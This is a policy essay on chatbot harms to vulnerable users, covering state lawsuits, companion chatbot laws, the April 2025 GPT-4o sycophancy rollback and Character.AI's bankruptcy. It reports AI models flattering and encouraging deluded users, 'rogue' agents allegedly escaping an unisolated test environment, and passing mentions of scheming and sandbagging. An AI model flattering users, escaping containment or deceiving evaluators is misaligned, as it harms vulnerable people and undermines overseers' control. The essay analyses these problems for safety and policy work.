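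Besides suicide and delusion, the complaints cover dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes. The concern about rogue agents stems from the Hugging Face break-in. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. Iowa's suit has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

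The states have put harm to vulnerable users and loss of control over advanced AI into the same complaints, although companies and legislatures usually deal with them separately. This makes legal sense, because the states accuse OpenAI in both cases of promising safety and not delivering it. It is less helpful for setting priorities, because protecting a teenager who confides in a chatbot and keeping an agent from escaping a sealed computer require entirely different safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't tell from one large penalty which to improve first.

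The remedies are just as mixed. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A state judge hearing a consumer protection case is not well equipped to decide whether a model is aligned, and judges in the eight states could disagree. They are better equipped to order age checks or independent testing of replies to suicidal users.

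OpenAI replies that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. It has a point, since a court order against OpenAI wouldn't protect someone using Grok. But states can enforce existing laws while they wait for better ones.

Other governments have filed similar suits. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Texas followed on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

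### Companion chatbot laws

Unlike a lawsuit, which usually comes after the harm, a statute can require safeguards beforehand. New York and California were the first states to pass laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
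| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, then at least every three hours |
| Extra rules for users known to be minors | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit material | None |
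| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. A general-purpose assistant with a long memory arguably qualifies, which matters because many of the documented cases involve ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

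Both laws concentrate on suicide, and neither requires companies to address delusions. A chatbot could tell a user every night that he is a prophet and still comply, as long as it reminded him that it was an AI and had a protocol for self-harm. The reminders may not help much. In the King's College London reports, 47 people believed that the AI was conscious, and someone can believe that while accepting that the chatbot isn't human.

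The three-hour interval is also so long that a 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would never see a reminder to take a break. And California's rules for minors apply only to users whom the company knows to be minors, so a company has fewer duties if it avoids finding out users' ages, and may take on new ones if it introduces age prediction.

California's legislators removed several stronger provisions before passing the bill. One would have banned unpredictable rewards designed to keep people using the product, a technique also used in slot machines. Another would have required regular outside audits.

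A third dropped provision would have required companies to count how often their chatbots raised the subject of suicide first. That number would bear directly on allegations like those of Habib's family, who say that ChatGPT introduced dark ideas unprompted. The enacted law instead requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will find that figure hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that a company got better at noticing distress, that more distressed people used its product, or that it repeated a crisis message users were ignoring.

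On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. Newsom objected that this could amount to a ban on children's use of such products. He was probably right about the effect, because no developer can promise that a language model will never say something harmful. It is less clear that banning children from companion apps would be bad, and Character.AI imposed much the same restriction on itself that month.

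In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The law stops companies from presenting unqualified products as therapists. But it mainly affects products described as therapy, such as Therabot, which have the best evidence of benefit. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't described as therapy can arguably still be used to discuss suicidal thoughts.

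### Federal inquiries and the threat to state laws

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies included Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. This kind of order collects information for a study and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It is useful because the agency can demand internal test results, which academic researchers can only request.

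The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) described a draft executive order that would have the Department of Justice challenge state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed a version that directed officials to set up a task force to bring those challenges and to propose legislation that would override many state AI laws.

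The order's exemption for child safety is narrow. It bars officials from proposing legislation that would override state laws protecting children, but the section that creates the task force has no such exemption. SB 243 is only partly a child safety law, because its suicide protocol protects users of every age. Federal officials could therefore respect the exemption and still propose overriding the protection that SB 243 gives adults.

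## Whether publicity and revenue will fix these harms

If federal officials did override state laws, users' safety would depend more on companies' choices. Some people think that would be enough, because a suicide linked to a chatbot brings lawsuits, headlines and lost customers, so the company will try to prevent the next one even if no one requires it to. On this view, legislators, researchers and donors should spend their marginal effort on dangers that don't hurt a company's business until it is too late, such as a hole in a weapons filter.

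The argument has three premises:

1. Harms to vulnerable users are expensive for the company whose chatbot contributed to them.
2. Companies can find these harms and know how to reduce them.
3. Reducing the harms costs a company less than it saves.

### Which victims the press covers

Adam Raine's case gave reporters almost everything they needed for a news story: a named boy, parents willing to speak, a famous company and pages of messages to quote. The lawsuit also gave them a date to publish on. American law generally protects reporters from libel claims when they accurately report what a court document alleges.

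Another explanation from psychology is the identifiable victim effect, a supposed tendency to care more about one known person than about many unknown ones. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported the effect even when people knew only that the victim had already been selected. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people gave more to a named girl than to a large group described in statistics. They warned that identifiable victims are likely to get too large a share of resources. If so, headlines about two teenagers could lead us to overrate vulnerable-user harm.

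The effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 study and failed to reproduce its result. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in their results, with a confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.3%. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found that charity appeals about one person worked no better than appeals about many.

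*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that an identified victim aroused more emotion but did not make people more willing to donate, and in one experiment made them less willing. The emotion may matter more than the donations for press coverage, since a reader can click on a moving story without giving anything. But none of the experiments studied editors, so the practical advantages of a lawsuit are a safer explanation for the coverage.

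Research on the social amplification of risk explains why one case can matter far beyond the harm it does directly. Roger Kasperson and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 1988, argued that journalists, campaigners and officials amplify or play down a hazard as they pass on information about it, and that the public's reaction then causes further harm. An event is amplified most when people see it as a sign of a new and poorly understood danger. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it changed the whole industry. People instead play down familiar dangers such as radon in houses.

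A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot is clearly likely to attract publicity. When a man gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot, the harm is easier to overlook, as it is with radon. It has no specific date, nobody sues, and he may not think anything is wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories by type of AI harm, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. A rough indication is that the two best-known victims, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, were both teenagers who died by suicide, while most people in the King's College London reports were adults, and delusions were far more common there than deaths.

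Adults with delusions do get some coverage. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, so most had neither outcome. But reporters had to investigate to find these cases, whereas they can learn about a death from a lawsuit without searching for it.

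Bad publicity also seems to hurt companies less than the argument assumes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April 2025. It had more than 800 million that October, two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, and later passed 1 billion. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

Courts can impose much larger costs, as Meta's settlement with the states shows. Companies face those costs because families sued, lawyers took their cases and attorneys general investigated. All of this is outside effort, so the costs are a poor reason to think outside effort is unnecessary.

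### What the companies knew before the publicity

OpenAI had early warnings. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models, and some Replika users said they relied on their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

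OpenAI also measured emotional attachment before the Raines sued. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a four-week study. Fang, Liu and colleagues later published the study, which linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence.

Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. There is also evidence that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Raine's messages. Both can be true if software scored the messages but no team had the job of acting on the scores.

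Character.AI missed problems that outsiders found easily. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that shortly after Setzer's mother sued, reporters at Futurism found many chatbots on the app devoted to suicide. Some claimed expertise in preventing it but drew users into roleplay that romanticised it. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a helpline. Character.AI had access to internal data that the reporters lacked, so it could surely have found these chatbots first.

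A company may also find a danger and do nothing. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI staff wanted to notify the Canadian police about the suspect's conversations and that the company's leaders overruled them. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), add that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. The allegation bears on whether companies act on the dangers they find, although the shooting's victims were not the chatbot's users.

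### What the order of events can prove

| Date | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Staff debate the risks of Replika | |
| February 2024 | | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | | Setzer's mother sues, and newspapers cover the case |
| March 2025 | Altman receives strange emails from users who think ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has | |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies on the 11th; OpenAI releases a sycophantic update on the 24th and 25th and starts withdrawing it on the 28th | |
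| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o; later that month Raine's parents sue | |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission sends questions; parental controls begin | Federal Trade Commission sends questions |
| October 2025 | Update improves replies to users in distress | Company announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits | The restriction takes full effect |
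| January 2026 | Age prediction begins | Company agrees in principle to settle several suits |
| August 2026 | Separate version for teenagers | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue, then Texas | Company files for bankruptcy |

Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so that update can't have contributed to his death, though earlier versions of the model could have. GPT-5, which flattered users less, came out before his parents sued, so their suit didn't cause that improvement. Press reports about delusions had begun by June, so they may have caused it.

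OpenAI released parental controls about a month after the suit. The timing suggests that the suit sped up the release, but OpenAI could already have been working on the controls for months. The dates alone don't show whether it built them because of the suit or only announced them sooner.

Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chats for minors a year after the Setzer suit, but less than two months after the Federal Trade Commission sent it questions. It told Fortune (2025) that the change was at least partly a response to regulators. A year of bad publicity had therefore not been enough, although the regulators might never have asked without it.

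Differences between companies are more informative than dates. By December 2025, most coverage of these harms concerned ChatGPT and Character.AI. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues that month, GPT-5.2 did well with a deluded user, while Gemini and Grok did badly. That fits the idea that publicity leads to improvements in the product named but not in its competitors. But Claude did as well as GPT-5.2 without comparable publicity, so a company can also act without public pressure. Four companies are too few to show how much publicity contributes.

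### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-documented failure with flattery is useful evidence because the company noticed the problem and reversed course within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the failure happened.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

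A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. Let the total score be

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.1$ the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With $w = 0.4$ the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The winner changes once $w$ passes one third, though neither reply has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

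The new version then did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health, but its checks on the model's personality were less formal than its protections against misuse. This gap is the clearest sign that something like the two-way division affected a company's practice, because a model that flattered a deluded user could still pass tests designed to prevent malicious use.

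According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts agree that the company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to people's unfavourable impressions.

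HH reached all users by Friday 25 April. Many immediately complained about absurd praise, and one user said the model had encouraged their idea for a café that would serve soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is only partial evidence that companies will fix their own problems, because the previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had said that the last couple of updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

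Ridicule from users therefore led OpenAI to withdraw the embarrassing version within days, but a less conspicuous version stayed in place for months. The episode did improve the company's process. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good.

In a press release, the Raine family's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project say the family expects to show that OpenAI's safety team had already objected to the original release of GPT-4o. No court has tested that claim.

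### Why a fix may cost more than it saves

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery also makes people say they will come back. A company that chooses between versions of a chatbot by how many users return will tend to choose the more flattering one unless it measures flattery separately.

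Some customers also resist the fix. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and some of them protested again. Even 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people, though the number would be smaller if the 0.1% is a share of daily users.

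The protests are evidence of emotional reliance, but they don't show that GPT-4o was harming everyone who missed it. Some users may have found it good company and been worse off with the safer model. OpenAI had a financial reason to listen to the protesters whether or not GPT-4o was harming them.

In October 2025, the same month OpenAI updated ChatGPT for users in distress, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had also announced that month that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

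We can write the company's choice as an inequality. It gains financially from a safeguard only if

$$c + r < \varphi H$$

where $c$ is the cost of building and running the safeguard, $r$ the revenue lost because people use the product less, $H$ the value of the harm prevented, and $\varphi$ the fraction of that harm that the company would have paid for through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year, loses $20 million in revenue and prevents harm worth $100 million. If the company would have paid for 20% of the harm, it spends $30 million to save $20 million. It would be better off leaving the safeguard out, even though its users would lose far more than it gains.

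The fraction $\varphi$ varies with the type of harm. When a teenager dies and the chat logs are complete, it may be large, and punitive damages could push it above 1. It is close to zero for an adult who spends a year deluded, recovers and tells nobody. Companies therefore have less financial reason to prevent harms that the press rarely covers.

A safeguard can also increase revenue by bringing in customers. The users who mocked the April update wanted less flattery, and schools may prefer a chatbot with good protections for children. In such cases the company's interests align with its users', and outsiders probably have little to add.

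More engagement is not always more profitable either. A chatbot company pays for computing whenever someone sends a message, so a subscriber who talks for hours can cost more than the subscription brings in. Advertising changes this, because users who talk longer see more advertisements.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Its finances don't fit very well with the idea that the market punished a harmful product, or with the idea that lawsuits and safety measures destroyed a popular one.

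Character.AI was already spending far more than it earned before anyone sued over Setzer's death. Computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month in 2024, according to figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, and that Bot Mutiny repeated in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports from the same declaration that subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024.

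By August 2026 the company's monthly revenue had risen to $5.3 million, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month combined. Even without legal bills or any other costs, it would have lost more than $4 million in its best month for revenue.

This matches the company's own account. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly because, according to Rijo, they and the regulators scared off investors, whose money a company with losses like these needs to survive. Larger rivals such as OpenAI can keep raising money, and Google can pay for a chatbot out of its advertising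 business.

The effect of excluding minors is harder to see. In October 2025 the company had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Adams's declaration puts the number of monthly users at 12 million. If the reported ages were right, the ban removed at most 2 million people and doesn't explain the other 6 million or so departures. But children lie about their age, and adults may have left because they disliked age checks. Rijo also points out that Adams didn't say when the 12 million was measured.

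Revenue reached its highest level nine months after the ban took full effect. This doesn't prove that the ban cost the company nothing, because it had added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it might have earned more with teenagers still chatting. But it shows that revenue can rise despite a safeguard that looks expensive, and that the ban probably wasn't the main cause of the collapse.

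The bankruptcy also shows a limit on how far lawsuits can deter a company, because it can't pay the people it harmed more than it owns. A start-up that expects either to become enormous or to fail has little reason to worry about whether it would owe $100 million or $1 billion. The bankrupt company's founders had also returned to Google two months before the first lawsuit, so whatever the company lost in 2026 came too late to influence the people who designed the app.

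The product has survived the company's bankruptcy. In early December, a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over assets without the old debts, so a new owner may be able to run the same chatbots without paying for past harm. Adams said the buyer is committed to the app's safety standards. In October, state attorneys general had already told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy.

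### Preventing harm and preventing blame

Even when publicity makes a company act, the company may adopt a safeguard that protects itself better than its users. An extreme example is a rule in the terms of use against discussing suicide, which gives the company an argument in court but which a desperate person is unlikely to read. Most safeguards could protect either the company or its users, and telling which requires looking at what happens to users afterwards.

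| Safeguard | Evidence that it prevents harm | Evidence that it mainly prevents blame |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | More people contact the helpline or tell somebody | Users ignore the message and keep receiving it |
| Ban on under-18s | Teenagers who leave are safer months later | They lie about their age or move to a similar app |
| Ending any conversation about suicide | Fewer attempts among the users affected | Fewer alarming transcripts, but just as many attempts |
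| Less flattering model | Fewer users develop delusions | Better scores on the company's own tests, with no change in users' lives |

Character.AI's ban is a good case for such a check. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban while others questioned how the company would verify ages. A follow-up survey of teenagers who had used the app could have shown where they went next. Wherever they went, the ban reduced the company's exposure to new lawsuits over minors' conversations.

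It also helps to check whether a safeguard covers people whose harm would never be reported in the news. If a company protects teenagers on its main product but leaves a more sycophantic model running for adults, or improves the paid version and neglects the free one, it is probably responding to blame. OpenAI's October 2025 update does fairly well by this standard, because it covered psychosis and emotional reliance as well as suicide, and applied to adults. But the published results can't show whether it changed anything in users' lives.

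A randomised trial could show which safeguards work, and it would need far fewer people if it measured sleep, friendships and distress instead of rare outcomes such as suicide. But if the results are bad, the company has created evidence that would not otherwise exist and that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand in the next lawsuit. Fear of liability can therefore discourage companies from doing this research, which is a strong reason for regulators to require it or for outside researchers to do it.

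## Whether a third category is the right answer

Publicity has improved some products and left many users unprotected, so developers still have to decide how much effort these harms deserve. One proposal is to give them a category of their own. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The two-way division assumes that headlines and grave harm come apart, so that reporters mostly cover minor failures and miss the worst ones.
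2. Vulnerable-user harms are both widely reported and grave.
3. They need different safeguards from reputational harm and from uplift harm.
4. Developers should therefore weigh them separately when they assign effort.

The conclusion is that harms to vulnerable users should be weighed separately, which doesn't necessarily mean spending more money on them. A company could accept all four steps of the argument, compare the harms, and still find that its next team should work on biological weapons.

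### Objections to each step

A defender of the two-way division could say that it sorts harms by who will deal with them if the safety team doesn't, not by how bad they are, and that press coverage is a sign that somebody will. This version is better, and one famous death can't refute it. But it works only if press coverage is a good guide to how much work is being done on a harm, and the press covers teenagers' suicides more than adults' delusions.

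Neither part of the second premise holds for the whole class. Some of these harms, such as gradual isolation, rarely make the news. As for severity, nobody has shown that chatbots raise the suicide rate. If ChatGPT raised it by 0.01% instead of the 1% assumed earlier, there would be about seven extra deaths a year among 800 million users, not 720.

Uneven news coverage is one more reason not to set priorities by headlines. The point about size is harder to answer. Psychosis, hospital admissions and broken marriages add to the total harm, but nobody knows by how much. The premise about the size of the harm is the one most likely to turn out false, and a developer who adopts the category should be ready to shrink it if good health data show that the harm is small.

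The third premise may support several categories instead of one, because these harms need different safeguards from one another. Sexual content for minors calls for age checks, delusions call for less flattery, and bad medical advice calls for accuracy. The best reply is that a weapons filter or an obscenity filter mainly assesses text, whereas most of these safeguards also have to assess something about the user, such as age or state of mind. Medical advice fits the category worst, because a wrong dose is wrong regardless of who asks. The category would be more coherent if it included medical advice only when the error comes from the chatbot's tendency to please the user, as seems to have happened with the woman in Seattle.

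Somebody could also accept the premises and reject the conclusion. A new category tends to lead to a new department that argues for its own growth, and a company can weigh a harm separately without creating either. Yet the lack of a category has already had consequences, since OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without any test for sycophancy. This is a good reason to give somebody responsibility for these harms and the power to delay a release, but it does little to justify a guaranteed share of the budget.

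### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is made up. Suppose that each safety team removes a fifth of whatever harm the teams before it have left. If $H$ is the yearly death toll without safeguards and $n$ teams are already at work, one more team prevents

$$0.2 \times H \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

deaths a year.

| | Uplift harm | Vulnerable-user harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year without safeguards | 5,000 | 1,000 |
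| Teams already at work | 10 | 2 |
| Expected deaths a year that remain | 537 | 640 |
| Deaths a year that one more team would prevent | 107 | 128 |

Harm from uplift is five times larger than harm to vulnerable users, but the next team should work on vulnerable users because ten teams have already done the most productive work on uplift.

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but a lawsuit has already persuaded the company to put a third team on vulnerable users. One more team there would prevent only 102 deaths, so that team should work on uplift instead. Defenders of the two-way division have this mechanism in mind, and they are right in this version of the example.

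The company shouldn't then put every later team on uplift. Once uplift has an eleventh team, a twelfth would prevent 86 deaths, while a team working on the other harm would prevent 102. With these numbers, the best choice keeps alternating between the two harms, so which one comes first matters less than it seems.

The example also shows the best reason for a separate category, which is that a company with only two can underestimate how much another team on vulnerable users would help. Suppose it counts its two teams on vulnerable users together with ten others that prevent obscene poems and similar embarrassments. The managers see twelve teams on "reputational" problems and calculate that a thirteenth would prevent about 14 deaths. It would actually prevent 128, because only two of the twelve teams help people in distress.

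For uplift, $H$ should include only the deaths that this company could prevent. AI Lab Watch argues that misuse through a company's own service is a relatively small problem, partly because a model does harm only if it helps attackers more than open, stolen or poorly guarded models already do. The site would put more effort into preventing theft of model weights and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If it is right, the next team may be better assigned to those problems than to either column of the table.

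OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accounts for the same problem. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. This exception wouldn't make sense for safeguards for users in distress, because a chatbot's good replies still help its users even when a rival's replies are bad.

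### Two scales instead of categories

One alternative is to drop categories and rate each harm separately for press salience and expected harm, as the earlier grid crudely does. Ratings can distinguish a teenager's death from an adult's lost job, which a category would group together. They can also change as evidence arrives, and nobody has to decide which category a new kind of harm belongs in. NVIDIA's framework moves slightly in this direction. According to METR, it bases the risk category on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

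Ratings also guard against gaps in protection that a third category could hide. If both teams in the example worked on teenage suicide, the table would show two teams on vulnerable users, but nobody would be protecting adults with delusions.

But press attention is the wrong second scale, because it matters only as a clue to how much others are doing, and a company can count its own teams directly. Expected harm is the right first scale, but the estimates are so uncertain that ratings would look far more precise than they are. Even with ratings, somebody has to be in charge of the harm, to design tests and object to releases. A sensible company would use a category to assign responsibility and rough ratings to direct the work within it.

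### Ordinary product safety

One view is that harms to vulnerable chatbot users need no new category in AI safety because they already fall under product safety regulation. Cars, medicines and cots also kill people one at a time, and governments regulate them without a theory of catastrophic risk, using design standards, incident reports, recalls and liability. These methods give full weight to scattered deaths, and courts can impose them on unwilling companies. The relevant experts are psychiatrists and paediatricians, who have little to learn from specialists in pathogens.

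OpenAI's arrangements largely fit this view. The company reports on mental health separately from its severe-risk work. Its February 2026 update describes parental controls, a council on wellbeing, a network of physicians and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. In June, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) called for an international institute for young people's safety with AI.

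Persuasion moved in the same direction when OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need societal solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

The weakness of this approach is that product regulators depend on someone noticing and reporting the injury. A parent knows when a cot has hurt a child, but a deluded user may think the chatbot is the only thing helping. Standards also take years to write, while a developer can change a model's personality overnight. New York's and California's companion chatbot laws don't mention delusions.

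Product safety still describes the required skills well. The department that handles vulnerable-user harm could reasonably look more like a car maker's safety division than a biosecurity team. But calling the work product safety doesn't settle how many resources it should get. If one department handles products and another handles catastrophes, someone above both has to compare what one more team would achieve in each.

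### The same failure of control

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the usual classifications miss what these cases share with later dangers. In September 2025 he argued that the chatbot's creators neither wanted nor intended its behaviour towards Adam Raine (*Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*, Health Tech World, 2025). Developers ask for one thing in training and get something slightly different. Soares expects that difference to matter more as systems become smarter, and called Raine's case "the seed of a problem" that could become catastrophic.

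The April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports him, because it made the model more flattering than OpenAI wanted. If the same cause could one day produce a catastrophe, sorting harms by victim overlooks what they have in common. Effort should then go to the cause, and the deaths would be a reason to work on alignment in general.

However, some of the harmful behaviour was intended. Meta's internal document permitted romantic conversations with children, and companion apps are designed to create attachment. A developer with perfect control over its model could still make these choices, and the model would carry them out more reliably.

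Later models also complicate the argument, because GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4o in tests with a simulated deluded user, so fairly ordinary training can fix much of the visible behaviour. Soares could reply that better behaviour in such tests doesn't show that the underlying problem has gone. AI Lab Watch makes a related criticism of xAI's 2025 plan against misalignment, which was to measure lying and sycophancy and then train or prompt the model to be more honest. It calls the plan deeply confused, partly because it would miss a model that was scheming subtly. A low sycophancy score is therefore good for users, but it is weak evidence that the developer can control the model.

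Soares proposes a global ban on advances towards superintelligence, AI that is more capable than humans at every task. Wise or not, the proposal doesn't help a developer decide whether the next team should work on age checks or a weapons filter. His view gives companies a reason to investigate and publish what went wrong in training, but it can't replace the other classifications.

### Severe-risk frameworks

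Sam Altman seemed to favour a different solution on 27 December 2025, when he announced that OpenAI was hiring a new head of preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes the job as reducing harms such as those to users' mental health and to cybersecurity. Altman's post called the effect of models on mental health "something we saw a preview of in 2025" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*).

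This idea is attractive because severe-risk frameworks have real power inside a company. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold can't go on sale until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and an internal advisory group reviews the evidence. The frameworks also influence legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Separate deaths can also add up to the scale that OpenAI calls severe. At the hypothetical rate of 720 a year, they would exceed 2,000 in three years.

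Little seems to have come of Altman's suggestion. The job listing kept the old wording about new risks of severe harm. In August 2026, while denying that it had disbanded its preparedness team, OpenAI told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. It did not mention one for mental health. Constantin also reported that OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, so the next version could be different.

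A practical obstacle is that the framework's tests don't measure the risk to vulnerable users. They estimate the most an attacker could get out of a model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses. The risk to a vulnerable user depends on how the released model tends to behave, so a very capable model can be safer for someone with delusions than a weak one.

OpenAI could get around this obstacle. Its framework also has "research categories" for risks that don't meet its five criteria but deserve study. Two of these, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, already cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI could add severe psychological harm to this list without treating it as similar to a biological weapon. That would commit the company to develop tests and review the results periodically, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone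 block a release.

### What current frameworks cover

| Document | Manipulation | Harm to users' mental health |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Excluded, because persuasion doesn't meet the criteria | OpenAI studies it outside the framework |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Covered, mainly as influence campaigns | No category |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not among the threats METR listed in December 2025 | Anthropic addresses it in Claude's constitution |
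| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Covered as a form of misuse | No category |
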